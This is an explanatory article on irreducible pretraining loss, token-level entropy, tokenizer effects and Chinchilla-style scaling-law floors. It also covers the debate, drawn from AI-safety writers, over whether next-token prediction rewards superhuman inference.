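# Irreducible loss, rare hard tokens and the pressure toward superhuman inference in language model training

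## What does pretraining loss measure, and why does part of it never go away?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) that might come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the network learns to predict each token in an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, using the tokens before it. The result is a base model. Pretraining lowers a single number, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text.

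People wrote most of this text, but predicting some of it well would require a mind more capable than any of its authors. Some researchers therefore argue that pretraining pushes models strongly toward superhuman cognition. The strength of this push depends on how much of the loss comes from such text and how much comes from text that no mind could predict any better.

### Scoring a sentence

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates a model's output with the opening words "So long and thanks for". In this example, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Once "all" is added to the context, the model predicts again and gives "the" a probability of 0.77.

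The loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The unit is the nat for natural logarithms and the bit for base-2 logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. The table shows the losses for the whole sentence. The probabilities for "all" and for the "the" that follows it come from the textbook, and the others are invented for the example.

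| Token | Probability | Loss in nats | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| So | 0.01 | 4.61 | 6.64 |
| long | 0.05 | 3.00 | 4.32 |
| and | 0.20 | 1.61 | 2.32 |
| thanks | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| for | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| all | 0.44 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| the | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| fish | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

The negative log-probabilities of the eight tokens sum to 11.14 nats, or 16.07 bits. Dividing by eight gives an average of 1.39 nats per token, which is the cross-entropy loss, usually just called "the loss". Its exponential is the perplexity, here about 4, meaning the model did as well as if it had been choosing evenly among four tokens at every step. The total is spread very unevenly across the tokens. The opening "So" accounts for two fifths of it, while "for" adds almost nothing.

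### Entropy plus divergence

Suppose that every context has a true distribution over next tokens, written p: the frequency with which each token would follow that context in text of this kind. Write q for the model's own distribution. The expected loss then splits exactly in two, an identity that Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, take as their starting point:

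loss = average of H(p) + average of KL(p‖q)

Both averages run over contexts. H(p) is the entropy of the next token, −Σ p(y) log p(y), which measures how uncertain the next token is given the context. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)], which measures the extra loss from predicting with q when the true distribution is p. The sum follows from the fact that, for any token y, −log q(y) equals −log p(y) plus log [p(y)/q(y)]. Averaging both sides over tokens drawn from p gives H(p) plus KL(p‖q).

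Only the divergence depends on the model. It is never negative and reaches zero only when q matches p, so a better predictor can shrink it as far as zero. The divergence is therefore the reducible loss. The entropy stays the same however good the predictor becomes, so it is called the irreducible loss, or the floor.

A coin flip is a simple example of irreducible loss. Suppose a report of a football match reads "the referee tossed the coin and it came up heads", and nothing earlier hints at the result. The best possible prediction gives heads and tails a probability of one half each, for a loss of 0.69 nats, or one bit. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.7 has a loss of 0.36 nats when the coin lands heads and 1.20 when it lands tails, which averages 0.78. More training could remove the extra 0.09 nats, but no model can average less than 0.69.

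In the text "17 + 26 = 43", the context determines the answer, typing errors aside, so the entropy is zero and a good enough predictor can reach zero loss on it. A weak model that gives "43" a probability of a quarter has a loss of 1.39 nats, twice the loss on the coin flip, and all of it is reducible. The size of the loss on a token is therefore little help in telling whether the token is noise or learnable. The coin flip is a noise token, meaning that the context leaves it undetermined. For this weak model, "43" is a learnable hard token, because the model predicts it badly even though the context allows a far better prediction.

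Most text is more predictable than a coin flip but less predictable than the answer to a sum. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) attributes the loss floor to information that bears on the output but is missing from the input. Arithmetic and formal proofs have no such gap. A factual question may leave out information that another document could supply, and creative writing depends on tastes and moods that the text doesn't record. Majumdar notes that even a correct program has some token-level entropy, because the programmer can choose the variable names.

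The entropy term, and so what counts as "irreducible", depends on how much context the predictor has. When the match report mentions the toss again three sentences later, the result adds nothing to the loss if the earlier sentence is still in context. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) make this precise in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. The loss of a model that sees the previous n tokens can fall no lower than the entropy of the next token conditional on those n. This entropy is a property of the data and decreases as n grows. The researchers estimated the decrease from the losses of trained models. Over short contexts, each doubling of n cut the loss by about a fifth on TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, and by about a sixth on Wikipedia articles.

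The other feature is that entropy does not depend on how much computation a prediction takes. The context determines the product of two fifty-digit numbers as fully as it determines 17 + 26, so both answers have zero entropy. A model that cannot multiply numbers that long, and gives all ten digits equal probability, loses 2.30 nats on every digit. The reducible loss therefore combines the loss from facts a model has not learned, habits of style it has not picked up, and conclusions it cannot work out. Some of those conclusions may also have been beyond any author of the text, given the same context, and reaching them would be superhuman inference.

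The identity is exact, but it doesn't give the value of the floor. Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, found that loss on images, video and mathematics problems follows a constant plus a term that shrinks as a power of model size or computing power. They called the constant "irreducible" loss and the shrinking term "reducible" loss, and they interpreted the constant as the entropy of the data. This interpretation assumes, as they state, that given unlimited data, and then unlimited size and computing power, the network could match the true distribution p exactly. If the loss would instead level off above the entropy of p, the constant also includes part of the divergence.

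### How training uses the loss

A network contains billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, which start out random. Training takes a batch of text, has the network predict each token from the true text before it, and computes the loss. A procedure known as backpropagation then works out, for every weight, how much the average loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The full list of these slopes is the gradient. The training program shifts each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss,

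new weights = old weights − step size × gradient,

and moves on to the next batch. This is gradient descent.

In Jurafsky and Martin's formula, the loss of a batch is the sum of its token losses divided by the number of tokens. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so a comma has the same weight in training as a token in the last step of a proof. *Reinforced Fast Weights via Next-Sequence Prediction* (2026) describes this equal weighting as a defect of the standard method, because it gives no extra weight to stretches of text that may be especially useful over a long context.

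Because the average loss weights every token equally, a large improvement on one rare token barely changes it. If a model learns a difficult inference that only one token in a batch of a million requires, and its loss on that token falls from 5 nats to 1, the average falls by four millionths of a nat. Lowering the loss on every token by a hundred-thousandth of a nat reduces the average by more than twice as much. This comparison is between reductions in loss, and the gradient of a single token is a separate quantity.

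Reducible and irreducible loss can't be separated in a single training example, only on average. Because the entropy does not depend on the weights, the expected gradient comes entirely from the divergence. Each record of a fair coin flip still shifts the weights toward predicting whichever side came up, but if the model already assigns each side a probability of one half, these shifts cancel out over many documents.

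### Tokens, bytes and tokenizers

A tokenizer is the program that splits text into tokens, and different models use different ones. Suppose a second tokenizer splits "thanks" into "thank" and "s", so that the example sentence has nine tokens, and a model using it has the same total loss of 11.14 nats on the sentence. Its loss is 1.24 nats per token instead of 1.39, and its perplexity is 3.4 instead of 4, even though its predictions are no better. For this reason, Jurafsky and Martin warn against comparing perplexities between models whose tokenizers differ much.

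The usual remedy is to divide by bytes, the units in which computers store text. A plain English letter or space takes one byte, so the sentence has 35 and costs 0.46 bits per byte under either tokenizer. In general,

bits per byte = tokens per byte × bits per token.

Figures in nats per byte work the same way. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024), which describes a widely used program for testing models, presents bits per byte as independent of the tokenizer.

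*Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) shows that loss per byte is not fully independent of the tokenizer. A model that has learned nothing spreads its probability evenly over its vocabulary, the list of tokens it can use. A larger vocabulary raises this model's loss on each token but splits the text into fewer tokens, and the two effects do not cancel. Its loss per byte is lowest with a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens on English web text and about 117,000 on Russian text. One untrained model can therefore score better than another only because of its tokenizer.

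They also prove that no measure can meet three conditions together: only the true distribution scores best, identical predictions always get identical scores, and all untrained models tie. Bits per byte fails only the third, so some untrained models start with better scores than others. This matters little when measuring how close a strong model has come to the floor, because the model is being compared with the true distribution, and a head start among untrained models hardly affects that comparison.

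Per-byte comparisons are more misleading between languages. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) points out that the same content can take different numbers of bytes in different scripts. A Hindi letter takes three bytes in UTF-8, the standard text encoding, while an English letter takes one.

Even within one language, the choice of text can affect loss more than the choice of model. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, compressed several texts with Qwen3 models, whose weights are openly available. This measures loss directly, because a predictor's loss in bits is very nearly the length of the file that a compressor built on it produces, not counting the size of the model itself. The model with 14 billion weights compressed news articles from 2026 to 0.60 bits per byte, compared with 3.03 for the ordinary compression program gzip. It compressed James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* to 1.87. A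 Qwen3 model less than a twentieth the size compressed the news articles to 0.80.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested large open base models on English web pages collected in August 2026, chosen to limit overlap with the training data. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had the lowest loss, at 0.334 nats per byte. Other models' tokenizers averaged between 4.7 and 4.9 bytes per token on the same pages. At that rate, the loss is about 1.6 nats per token, equivalent to giving each correct token a probability of about one in five. Their fitted estimate of the irreducible loss is 0.317 nats per byte, with a range from 0.260 to 0.334, so anywhere from none to about a fifth of the model's loss could be reducible. This measurement leaves open how much of the remaining loss in strong models would take superhuman inference to remove, and how strongly training pushes models to remove it.

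## Does predicting human text reward ability beyond any author's?

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against the common view that a model trained on human text can become at most as capable as the people who wrote it. His argument rests on the difference between writing a text and predicting it. A writer can choose what to say, look something up, or wait to see what happens, while a predictor has to work from only the words so far.

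### Texts that are easier to write than to predict

Yudkowsky's first example is a list in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes. With small numbers, a line might read "11021, 103, 107". The writer only has to pick two primes and multiply them. A model reading from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes. Nearly all the difficulty is in predicting the first prime, because dividing the product by it gives the second.

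Computer scientists believe that no ordinary computer could factor the product of two 300-digit primes in any reasonable time. The product still determines both primes, so all of a model's loss on them is reducible, as it is for the multiplication of fifty-digit numbers. A model that guesses every digit has a loss of about 690 nats on the first prime alone.

The second example is a list of hashes, each followed by its plaintext. A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, and cryptographers design them to be quick to compute and impractical to reverse. A short program can write the list in seconds, but predicting the plaintexts from the hashes means breaking the function. Yudkowsky adds that forging a convincing list would be far easier, since the forger can choose the plaintexts first and then compute the hashes.

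His third example is the results section of a scientific paper. The scientists ran the experiment and wrote down what happened, so they didn't have to foresee the outcome, and perhaps nobody could have. A model that predicts the results from the methods section has to forecast the outcome. News reports pose the same problem.

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar example from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI. A model that can predict the murderer's name at the end of a detective story must have worked it out from the clues, whereas the novelist may have picked the murderer first and written the clues to fit.

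They then built artificial data with the same property. A program took random 32-bit strings and applied a simple rule to each one four times. The model saw each string with some bits removed and had to predict the program's output. The program had the whole string, so it never had to infer a missing bit. The model learned to narrow down the missing bits as it read the output, and its loss fell to the lowest possible value. However, the computing power this took grew exponentially with the number of missing bits, as one would expect if the model tried every possible setting of those bits and discarded the ones that disagreed with the output so far.

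In an easier version, the program drew symbol sequences from a probability table, and the model saw only part of the table. The model learned to estimate the missing entries from the sequence itself, and its loss again matched the theoretical minimum. In both experiments, training on prediction produced inference that the source of the data never performed, though the resources this required were small in the easier version and rose steeply in the other.

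### No ceiling at human level

The formula for the loss does not include the author's ability. If a model is as capable as the best human author, and better inference would still improve its predictions on some tokens, it can lower its loss further by becoming more capable. Yudkowsky's examples therefore imply that the objective still rewards improvement once a model reaches human level, but not that any real network will get beyond that level or that the reward for doing so is large.

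In a comment under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky said he was answering people who claim that training a model to imitate human text cannot make it smarter than the text. One commenter had heard this claim from skilled Google engineers, who changed their minds when they heard the hash example. Another commenter argued that the examples were irrelevant because nothing suggests that networks of a realistic size could ever predict so well, and that anyone who wants others to worry about this has the burden of proof. It is fair to demand evidence for a forecast, but Yudkowsky was rebutting a claim of impossibility.

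One reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* preferred a more modest post called *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities? No.* Its main example is the games on the web between chess engines such as Stockfish, which play far better than any person. Predicting their moves well takes superhuman skill at chess, even if a person typed the games in. More generally, text depends on everything that caused it, and the author is only the last of those causes. The post claims only that human authorship sets no limit, and leaves open whether a network could learn to play so well.

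Games between people are a harder case for Yudkowsky's argument. titotal, a commenter on his post, objected that a model trained only on human chess games would learn to predict Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, and the chess engine Stockfish would still beat it easily. Tom Shlomi replied that this would be true if texts always followed the order of events, but many give the outcome first. If a record names the winner before listing the moves, the model has to predict moves that lead to that win. Order made some difference in practice when Finzi and colleagues trained models on records of online chess games. Models given the final position before the moves had a higher loss than models given it at the end, but by the researchers' measure they learned more structure from the games.

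*The Limit Of Prediction Is Not Omniscience* (2025) argues that better prediction does not lead to superintelligence, because it brings a model closer to the distribution of web text, which contains no superintelligent behaviour. Even a model that knew how to make advanced AI safe would continue the opening "The solution to alignment is" with the kind of thing people write after those words, because the real solution would be a bad prediction.

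This is a good point about what such a model would write, but it is weaker against Yudkowsky's examples, because their text already contains the hard answer. The same essay has a second argument that does apply to results sections. A body of text may fit many explanations equally well, so even perfect inference could leave the next result uncertain. A model trained on a fixed collection of text cannot run experiments to rule explanations out, as scientists do.

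### A hard task can teach nothing hard

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Yudkowsky that he also expects predictors to become much smarter than people in the limit. But he doubted that the difficulty of the task means much for a model nowhere near that limit. He compared it to a game of rock-paper-scissors in which the player first sees the opponent's move encrypted with RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But if a program trained on the game wins only a third of the time, as it would by guessing, we learn nothing interesting about the program from the difficulty of perfect play.

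The encrypted message determines the move, so the move has zero entropy given the message, and a player who gives the three moves equal probability has a reducible loss of 1.10 nats per game. (In practice RSA mixes random data into each message, so the player can't simply encrypt all three moves and compare.) Gradient descent can remove this loss only if some small change in the weights makes the predictions slightly better. With good encryption, no such change exists, because a partly correct decryption method does no better than chance. The updates from individual games point in different directions and cancel out, much as they do for a coin flip.

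In *Arrows of Time for Large Language Models*, Papadopoulos, Wenger and Hongler (2024) ran an experiment close to Yudkowsky's first example. They generated 100 million strings, each containing two primes below 100,000 and their product, and trained two copies of a network with about 400 million weights. One copy received the primes first and had to predict the product. It learned to multiply imperfectly, with a loss of 4.55 nats on the whole product.

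The other copy read the strings backward, so the product came before the primes. Its loss on the larger prime was 8.41 nats, compared with 8.98 for a model that ignores the product, which is equivalent to raising the probability of the right prime from about 1 in 8,000 to 1 in 4,500. Given the larger prime, it predicted the smaller one almost perfectly, with a loss of 0.02 nats.

An ordinary computer program can factor a ten-digit number in a fraction of a second. The network was small by current standards and could not write out intermediate steps. It learned almost nothing about factoring from 100 million examples, even though its reducible loss was large.

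In real text, order seems to matter much less. Papadopoulos and colleagues also trained networks to read English web text backward, so that conclusions often came before the reasons for them. Their loss was 2.902 nats per token, compared with 2.880 for networks reading forward, a difference of 0.76%. A perfect predictor would have the same total loss in both directions, so the gap comes from the limits of the networks. The gap was close to zero in the smallest networks and grew with size. It doesn't measure how much hard inference either direction requires, because loss common to both directions cancels out.

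Partial understanding lowers the loss on a results section, but not on an encrypted message. Someone who learns a little more chemistry can forecast the yield of a reaction a little better, so gradient descent can improve a model's predictions in small steps. The primes and hashes are Yudkowsky's clearest evidence that a perfect predictor would be superhuman, but they are poor evidence that training moves a model in that direction. Results sections are a less tidy example but better evidence for this second claim.

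### Ability copied from people

Christiano's other reply to Yudkowsky distinguishes two possible sources of a model's ability. A model might do its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or it might do that thinking by predicting what a person would say, which means copying steps of reasoning that people wrote down. The copied steps lead the model to correct conclusions for the same reasons they work for people.

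Christiano suggests a comparison to help tell these apart. A model would first predict the outcome of a news story directly, then predict the words of a person thinking step by step about how the story will turn out. If the second method gives better forecasts, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. He expected each method to be better in some ways, since models pick up a great deal of unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack.

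In the limit, he wrote, a model would be smart enough to have almost no use for the human steps. But he expected AI to transform the world well before that limit, so the balance between the two is an empirical question. That balance affects how strongly training pushes models toward superhuman inference, because reasoning copied from people can improve until it matches the best reasoning in the text without requiring any inference beyond the authors' own.

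### Where a limited predictor spends its capacity

Jan Kulveit, also an AI safety researcher, agreed with Yudkowsky that the task has no ceiling at human level, but he thought the post's reasoning was faulty, particularly its claim that GPT-4's training task is harder than being a human. Human brains also work partly by predicting sensory input, an idea known as predictive coding. Scott Alexander's essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes the neuroscience behind it. This task has no upper limit either. Kulveit mentions a friend who helped analyse data from the Large Hadron Collider, which required a mental model of vast numbers of particle collisions. If both tasks are unlimited, how hard they are to do perfectly can't explain how models and people differ.

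Kulveit stressed that both are bounded, so each has to use its limited resources where they reduce prediction error the most. He applied this to another of Yudkowsky's examples, in which a person makes up nonsense words and a mighty mind gives the next one, "mongo", a probability of 20%. A smart but bounded mind would probably spend little effort on text that looks like a list of random words. He made a similar argument about human errors. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to imitate the process that produced it, while predicting a random error is like predicting lottery numbers. Kulveit noted that some people do try to predict the lottery, but their attempts are little evidence of what people can do.

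Even a huge reduction in loss on one kind of text barely lowers the average loss if that text is rare enough. Suppose one line in every ten billion tokens contains the product of two 300-digit primes followed by the primes. A network that could factor the product would reduce its loss by 690 nats on each such line, or about 7 hundred-millionths of a nat per token on average. Learning a turn of phrase that occurs once in a million tokens, and reduces the loss by a tenth of a nat each time, would lower the average loss more and take up far less of the network.

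### The direction of the gradient and its size

In the later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one participant defended Yudkowsky against Kulveit by arguing that the post was about the gradient of the loss for a model with roughly human abilities, and wasn't meant to compare the two tasks at their optimum. On this reading, the post's examples are cases where that gradient obviously points toward better inference than people can manage. The reply from Kulveit's side was that he had disputed only the step in the argument that compares the difficulty of the two tasks, not this broad claim.

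This reading makes Yudkowsky's conclusion easier to defend, but it also narrows it. A gradient has a direction and a size, and the examples concern only the direction. With tokens grouped by kind, the expected gradient is a weighted sum:

expected gradient = sum over kinds of token of (share of tokens × average gradient on that kind)

Tokens that require superhuman inference add a term to this sum. The term may be tiny if such tokens are rare. If no small change in the weights improves the predictions, as in encrypted rock-paper-scissors, the term may be close to zero and its direction is uncertain.

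### Five kinds of token

How strongly pretraining pushes toward superhuman inference depends on what it would take to predict each token better. The table sorts tokens on that basis.

| Kind of token | Example | What a better prediction would need |
|---|---|---|
| Undetermined by the context | A randomly generated access key in a configuration file | Nothing would help |
| Needs a fact the model lacks | "Kenya", after "a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of" | Wider reading or better memory |
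| Needs inference people can do | The name of a point in a geometry proof | Reasoning at a human level |
| Needs inference no author could do, but some feasible system could | "Fever", in the notes on a patient with an unknown disease | Superhuman inference |
| Determined in principle, but infeasible to compute | The prime factors of a 600-digit number | More computation than any real system could perform |

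Only tokens that need inference beyond every author, but within reach of some feasible system, push a model toward superhuman inference.

*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) reports that language models have become much more accurate than people at predicting the next word. It points to their better memory for their training text and for the words just before. A model with an enormous memory can supply facts that a person lacks, and so predict better on average than anyone without working out anything that a person couldn't. Whether models trained only on prediction have surpassed people at inference has to be tested separately.

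The geometry example comes from *AI and humanity's long conversation* (2026). From the sentence alone, a mathematician can tell that the missing token is probably a symbol for a point. The rest of the paragraph doesn't determine which point, but a reader who knows some geometry and has read the previous page can be almost certain.

Yudkowsky notes that people may spend hours or days on a text, while GPT-4 has to predict each token in a fixed number of steps, perhaps 200. Predicting a carefully worked argument at that pace would take superhuman speed. But the argument's author could work out the conclusion given enough time, so training a model to predict it rewards reasoning that is faster than the author's, but not necessarily deeper.

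*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of an unknown disease, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors record what happens to patients with a disease that nobody understands. One patient is a bat farmer who arrives with a cough and later develops a fever. A weak model predicts "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". To do much better, a model would need something like a theory of the disease, which none of the doctors has. The task is unlike breaking a code, and even a partly correct theory would improve the model's predictions.

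The loss on a single token can include both a part that superhuman inference could remove and a part that is irreducible. Suppose half of a set of patients develop a fever, and the best a doctor can do is predict a 50% chance for each, which gives an average loss of 0.69 nats. If a correct theory would sort the patients into one group with a 90% chance of fever and another with a 10% chance, the average loss would fall to 0.33 nats. The difference of 0.37 nats is the reward for superhuman inference, and the remaining 0.33 is noise that no theory could remove.

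The line between superhuman and infeasible inference depends on the computing power available. In the hidden-bits experiment by Finzi and colleagues, the model could infer a few missing bits, but the computation needed grew exponentially with the number missing. An extreme case is the output of a pseudorandom number generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. A 128-bit seed might produce a million bits of output. The true entropy of that output is at most 128 bits, but a predictor without the seed and with realistic computing power would incur a loss of about a million bits. For any model that people could build, such text is as unpredictable as coin flips, so the constant that researchers fit as the irreducible loss includes the loss on it.

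## How much of the loss do scaling fits call irreducible?

Estimates of the floor long predate neural language models. Claude Shannon made the best-known one in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951). He showed people part of a text, had them guess the next letter until they got it right, and recorded how many guesses each letter took. From these counts he calculated that, with 100 letters of context, the entropy of English is between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, counting the space as a 27th letter.

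The number of guesses shows how someone ranks the possible letters, but not how confident they are. Thomas Cover and Roger King therefore had people bet on the next letter, in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English* (1978). A correct bet paid 27 for 1, so a person who spread the money evenly over all 27 symbols would neither gain nor lose. If a bettor starts with one unit of money and has S units after n letters,

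entropy estimate = log₂ 27 − (log₂ S)/n

Guessing evenly gives a loss of 4.75 bits per letter. Cover and King's result was about 1.3 bits per letter, and the difference means that a bettor's money grew about elevenfold with each letter.

The betting estimate includes a divergence term, as a language model's loss does, so on average it can only overstate the entropy. *Scaling limit of the Random Language Model* (2026) extrapolates the losses of several open models to unlimited context. The limits are 0.71 to 0.84 bits per character on C4, a widely used collection of web text, 0.69 on Wikipedia and 1.20 on poetry. The true entropy could be lower still, and more context resolves this uncertainty only gradually. *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026) notes that entropy estimates for language converge extremely slowly.

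### Extrapolating to an ideal predictor

Scaling laws give a different kind of estimate. Researchers train many models of different sizes on different amounts of text, fit a formula to their losses, and work out what the loss would be for an unlimited model with unlimited text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million weights to more than 16 billion, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. Their formula is

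L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of weights, which most papers call parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The fit chooses the other five constants.

The formula starts from an exact decomposition. Write f\* for the ideal predictor, f_N for the best possible network with N weights, and f_ND for the network that training on D tokens actually produces. Then

L(f_ND) = L(f\*) + [L(f_N) − L(f\*)] + [L(f_ND) − L(f_N)]

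The first term, E, represents the entropy of the text. The second is the loss added by the network's limited size, and the third is the loss added by training it on limited text for a limited number of steps. Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that the second term is a power of N alone and the third a power of D alone. The exponents they found were smaller than the value of about one half that theory suggested for much simpler cases.

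Their constants were E = 1.69 nats per token, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. They also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens. At that size the formula gives

- cost of limited size: 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 = 0.083 nats
- cost of limited training: 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 = 0.163 nats
- total loss: 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94 nats

About 0.25 of the 1.94 nats is therefore reducible, or 13%.

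None of the fitted models came close to a loss of 1.69. The scale on the researchers' chart of the runs starts at 2.00 nats, so E is an extrapolation well beyond the data. Some constant still seems necessary. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* fits the loss of a family of open models on mathematics both with and without a floor, and warns that the fit without one predicts too low a loss at very large compute.

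E is also an average over a particular mixture of text. Chinchilla's training text was 45% general web pages, 30% books, 10% C4, 10% news, 4% code and 1% Wikipedia. On separate test collections, Hoffmann and colleagues measured a loss of 0.337 bits per byte on code from GitHub, 0.667 on web pages and 1.026 on chat logs from Ubuntu users. Each kind of text has its own floor, and the floor for the GitHub code is at most 0.337. A model could be close to the floor on one kind of text and far from it on another.

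### What was wrong with the first fit

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce these constants. They recovered the losses of 240 training runs, to within about 0.01 nats, from the colours of the dots in a published chart. The published formula fitted these losses badly. Its error ranges were also implausibly narrow, since they would have required about 600,000 runs.

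The main mistake was that Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the fitting error over the runs when they should have summed it. Averaging made each improvement look tiny, so the program searching for the best constants stopped before it found them. One of the lead authors confirmed this explanation. The other mistake was rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the paper, which makes the predicted loss from limited training data about 13% too high at 100 billion tokens.

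The new constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. The table gives the loss at Chinchilla's size under each set of constants.

| Nats per token | First fit, as published | First fit, unrounded | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Cost of limited size | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.082 |
| Cost of limited training | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.92 | 1.97 |
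| Reducible share | 13% | 12% | 8% |

The two fits give similar estimates of how much a larger network would reduce the loss. In the refit, though, most of the reduction that the original fit assigned to more text becomes part of the irreducible loss. Rounding explains only about one percentage point of the difference in the reducible share.

The two fits predict nearly the same total loss at Chinchilla's size, but training a larger model could distinguish them. For a model with ten times as many weights, trained on ten times as much text with about a hundred times the compute, the original fit predicts a loss of 1.81 nats, slightly below the refit's floor, while the refit predicts 1.89.

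The standard error of E in the refit is 0.03 nats. If E moves by two standard errors either way while the total loss stays at 1.97, the reducible share ranges from about 5% to 11%. This range accounts for noise in the data but not for the possibility that the formula has the wrong shape.

Hoffmann and colleagues are best known for advising developers to increase model size and training text in equal proportion. The success of this advice is not evidence for their value of E, because the advice does not depend on E. To find the best model for a fixed amount of computing power, one differentiates the formula with respect to N and sets the result to zero, which removes the constant E, as the derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows. The exponents do affect the advice. The first fit implied about 70 training tokens per weight, while Chinchilla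 had 20, and the refit agrees with 20.

Other work did depend on the full set of constants. Besiroglu and colleagues list several examples, including Epoch AI's own upper estimate of the computing power needed to train a model that could replace human researchers.

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports a fit to C4 alone that uses data from Hoffmann and colleagues and requires the two exponents to be equal. Its irreducible loss is 1.87 nats per token. At Chinchilla's size the formula gives a loss of 2.02 nats, of which 0.16, again about 8%, is reducible.

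### Floors from newer models

In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied how to train a model when text is scarce but computing power is not. Using between 200 million and 1.6 billion tokens from DCLM, a collection of web text, they estimated the lowest loss that each of three training methods could reach with unlimited computing power. With 200 million tokens, the estimated limit for the standard method was 3.75 nats per token. A much stronger penalty on large weights lowered the limit to 3.43, and averaging the predictions of many separately trained models lowered it to 3.17.

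They then extrapolated each method's loss to unlimited text and got floors between 1.89 and 1.96. If every method would learn the true distribution from unlimited text, all three floors should equal the entropy, so their close agreement is encouraging. But each floor is extrapolated from losses at only four amounts of text, and the losses at the smallest amount are more than a nat above the floor. The researchers expect these fits to be noisy.

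A scaling law can forecast the next model's loss well without giving a precise estimate of the floor. Marin's *About Delphi* reports that the team published a forecast for the largest model in its Delphi scaling study, with 25 billion weights, before training it. The forecast used 300 times less computing power than the training run and came within 0.2% of the final loss. But this tests the curve only up to that model's scale, and the floor is the limit the curve approaches as models and data keep growing. The two Chinchilla fits, for example, differ by about 2% in the loss at Chinchilla's size and by about 7% in the floor.

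Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated loss floors for text on which they also measured some of the strongest open models. The first was FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web pages selected for educational quality, with context limited to 512 bytes. Extrapolating from the losses of public models gave a floor of 0.593 bits per byte. Kimi-K2-Base had the lowest measured loss, 0.638, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base had 0.682 under the same conditions. By this estimate, 7% of Kimi's loss and 13% of DeepSeek's is reducible.

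Their floor for web pages from August 2026, 0.317 nats per byte, comes from 28 sets of models in five families, including Delphi. They fitted separate curves to each family but required all the curves to share one floor. To test how well the data determined that floor, they fixed it at a series of other values and refitted the curves each time. They kept every value that raised the squared error by at most about 26%, which gave a range from 0.260 to 0.352.

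The fit alone allows an irreducible loss above 0.334, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base has already reached 0.334, so the researchers cut the range off there. An earlier fit on C4 gave an irreducible loss of 0.437 nats per byte, which is too high because GLM-4.5-Base has reached 0.417. The researchers still use that earlier estimate in one comparison.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base's loss on the recent web pages is 0.48 bits per byte, below the lower of Shannon's two figures. The comparison is loose because Shannon used different text with a smaller alphabet, and his subjects had only 100 letters of context. Even so, the human experiments clearly do not give a lower bound on the loss of modern models on web pages.

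The table lists the estimates from scaling fits. The first three losses come from the fitted formulas at Chinchilla's size, the fourth is the projected limit for 200 million tokens, and the rest were measured.

| Source | Text | Floor | Loss | Reducible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | Chinchilla's training mixture | 1.69 nats per token | 1.94 | 13% |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | Chinchilla's training mixture | 1.82 nats per token | 1.97 | 8% |
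| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | C4 | 1.87 nats per token | 2.02 | 8% |
| Kim and colleagues | DCLM | 1.89–1.96 nats per token | 3.17 | 38–40% |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | FineWeb-Edu, short context | 0.593 bits per byte | 0.638 (Kimi-K2-Base) | 7% |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Web pages, August 2026 | 0.317 nats per byte (0.260–0.334) | 0.334 (DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base) | 5% (0–22%) |
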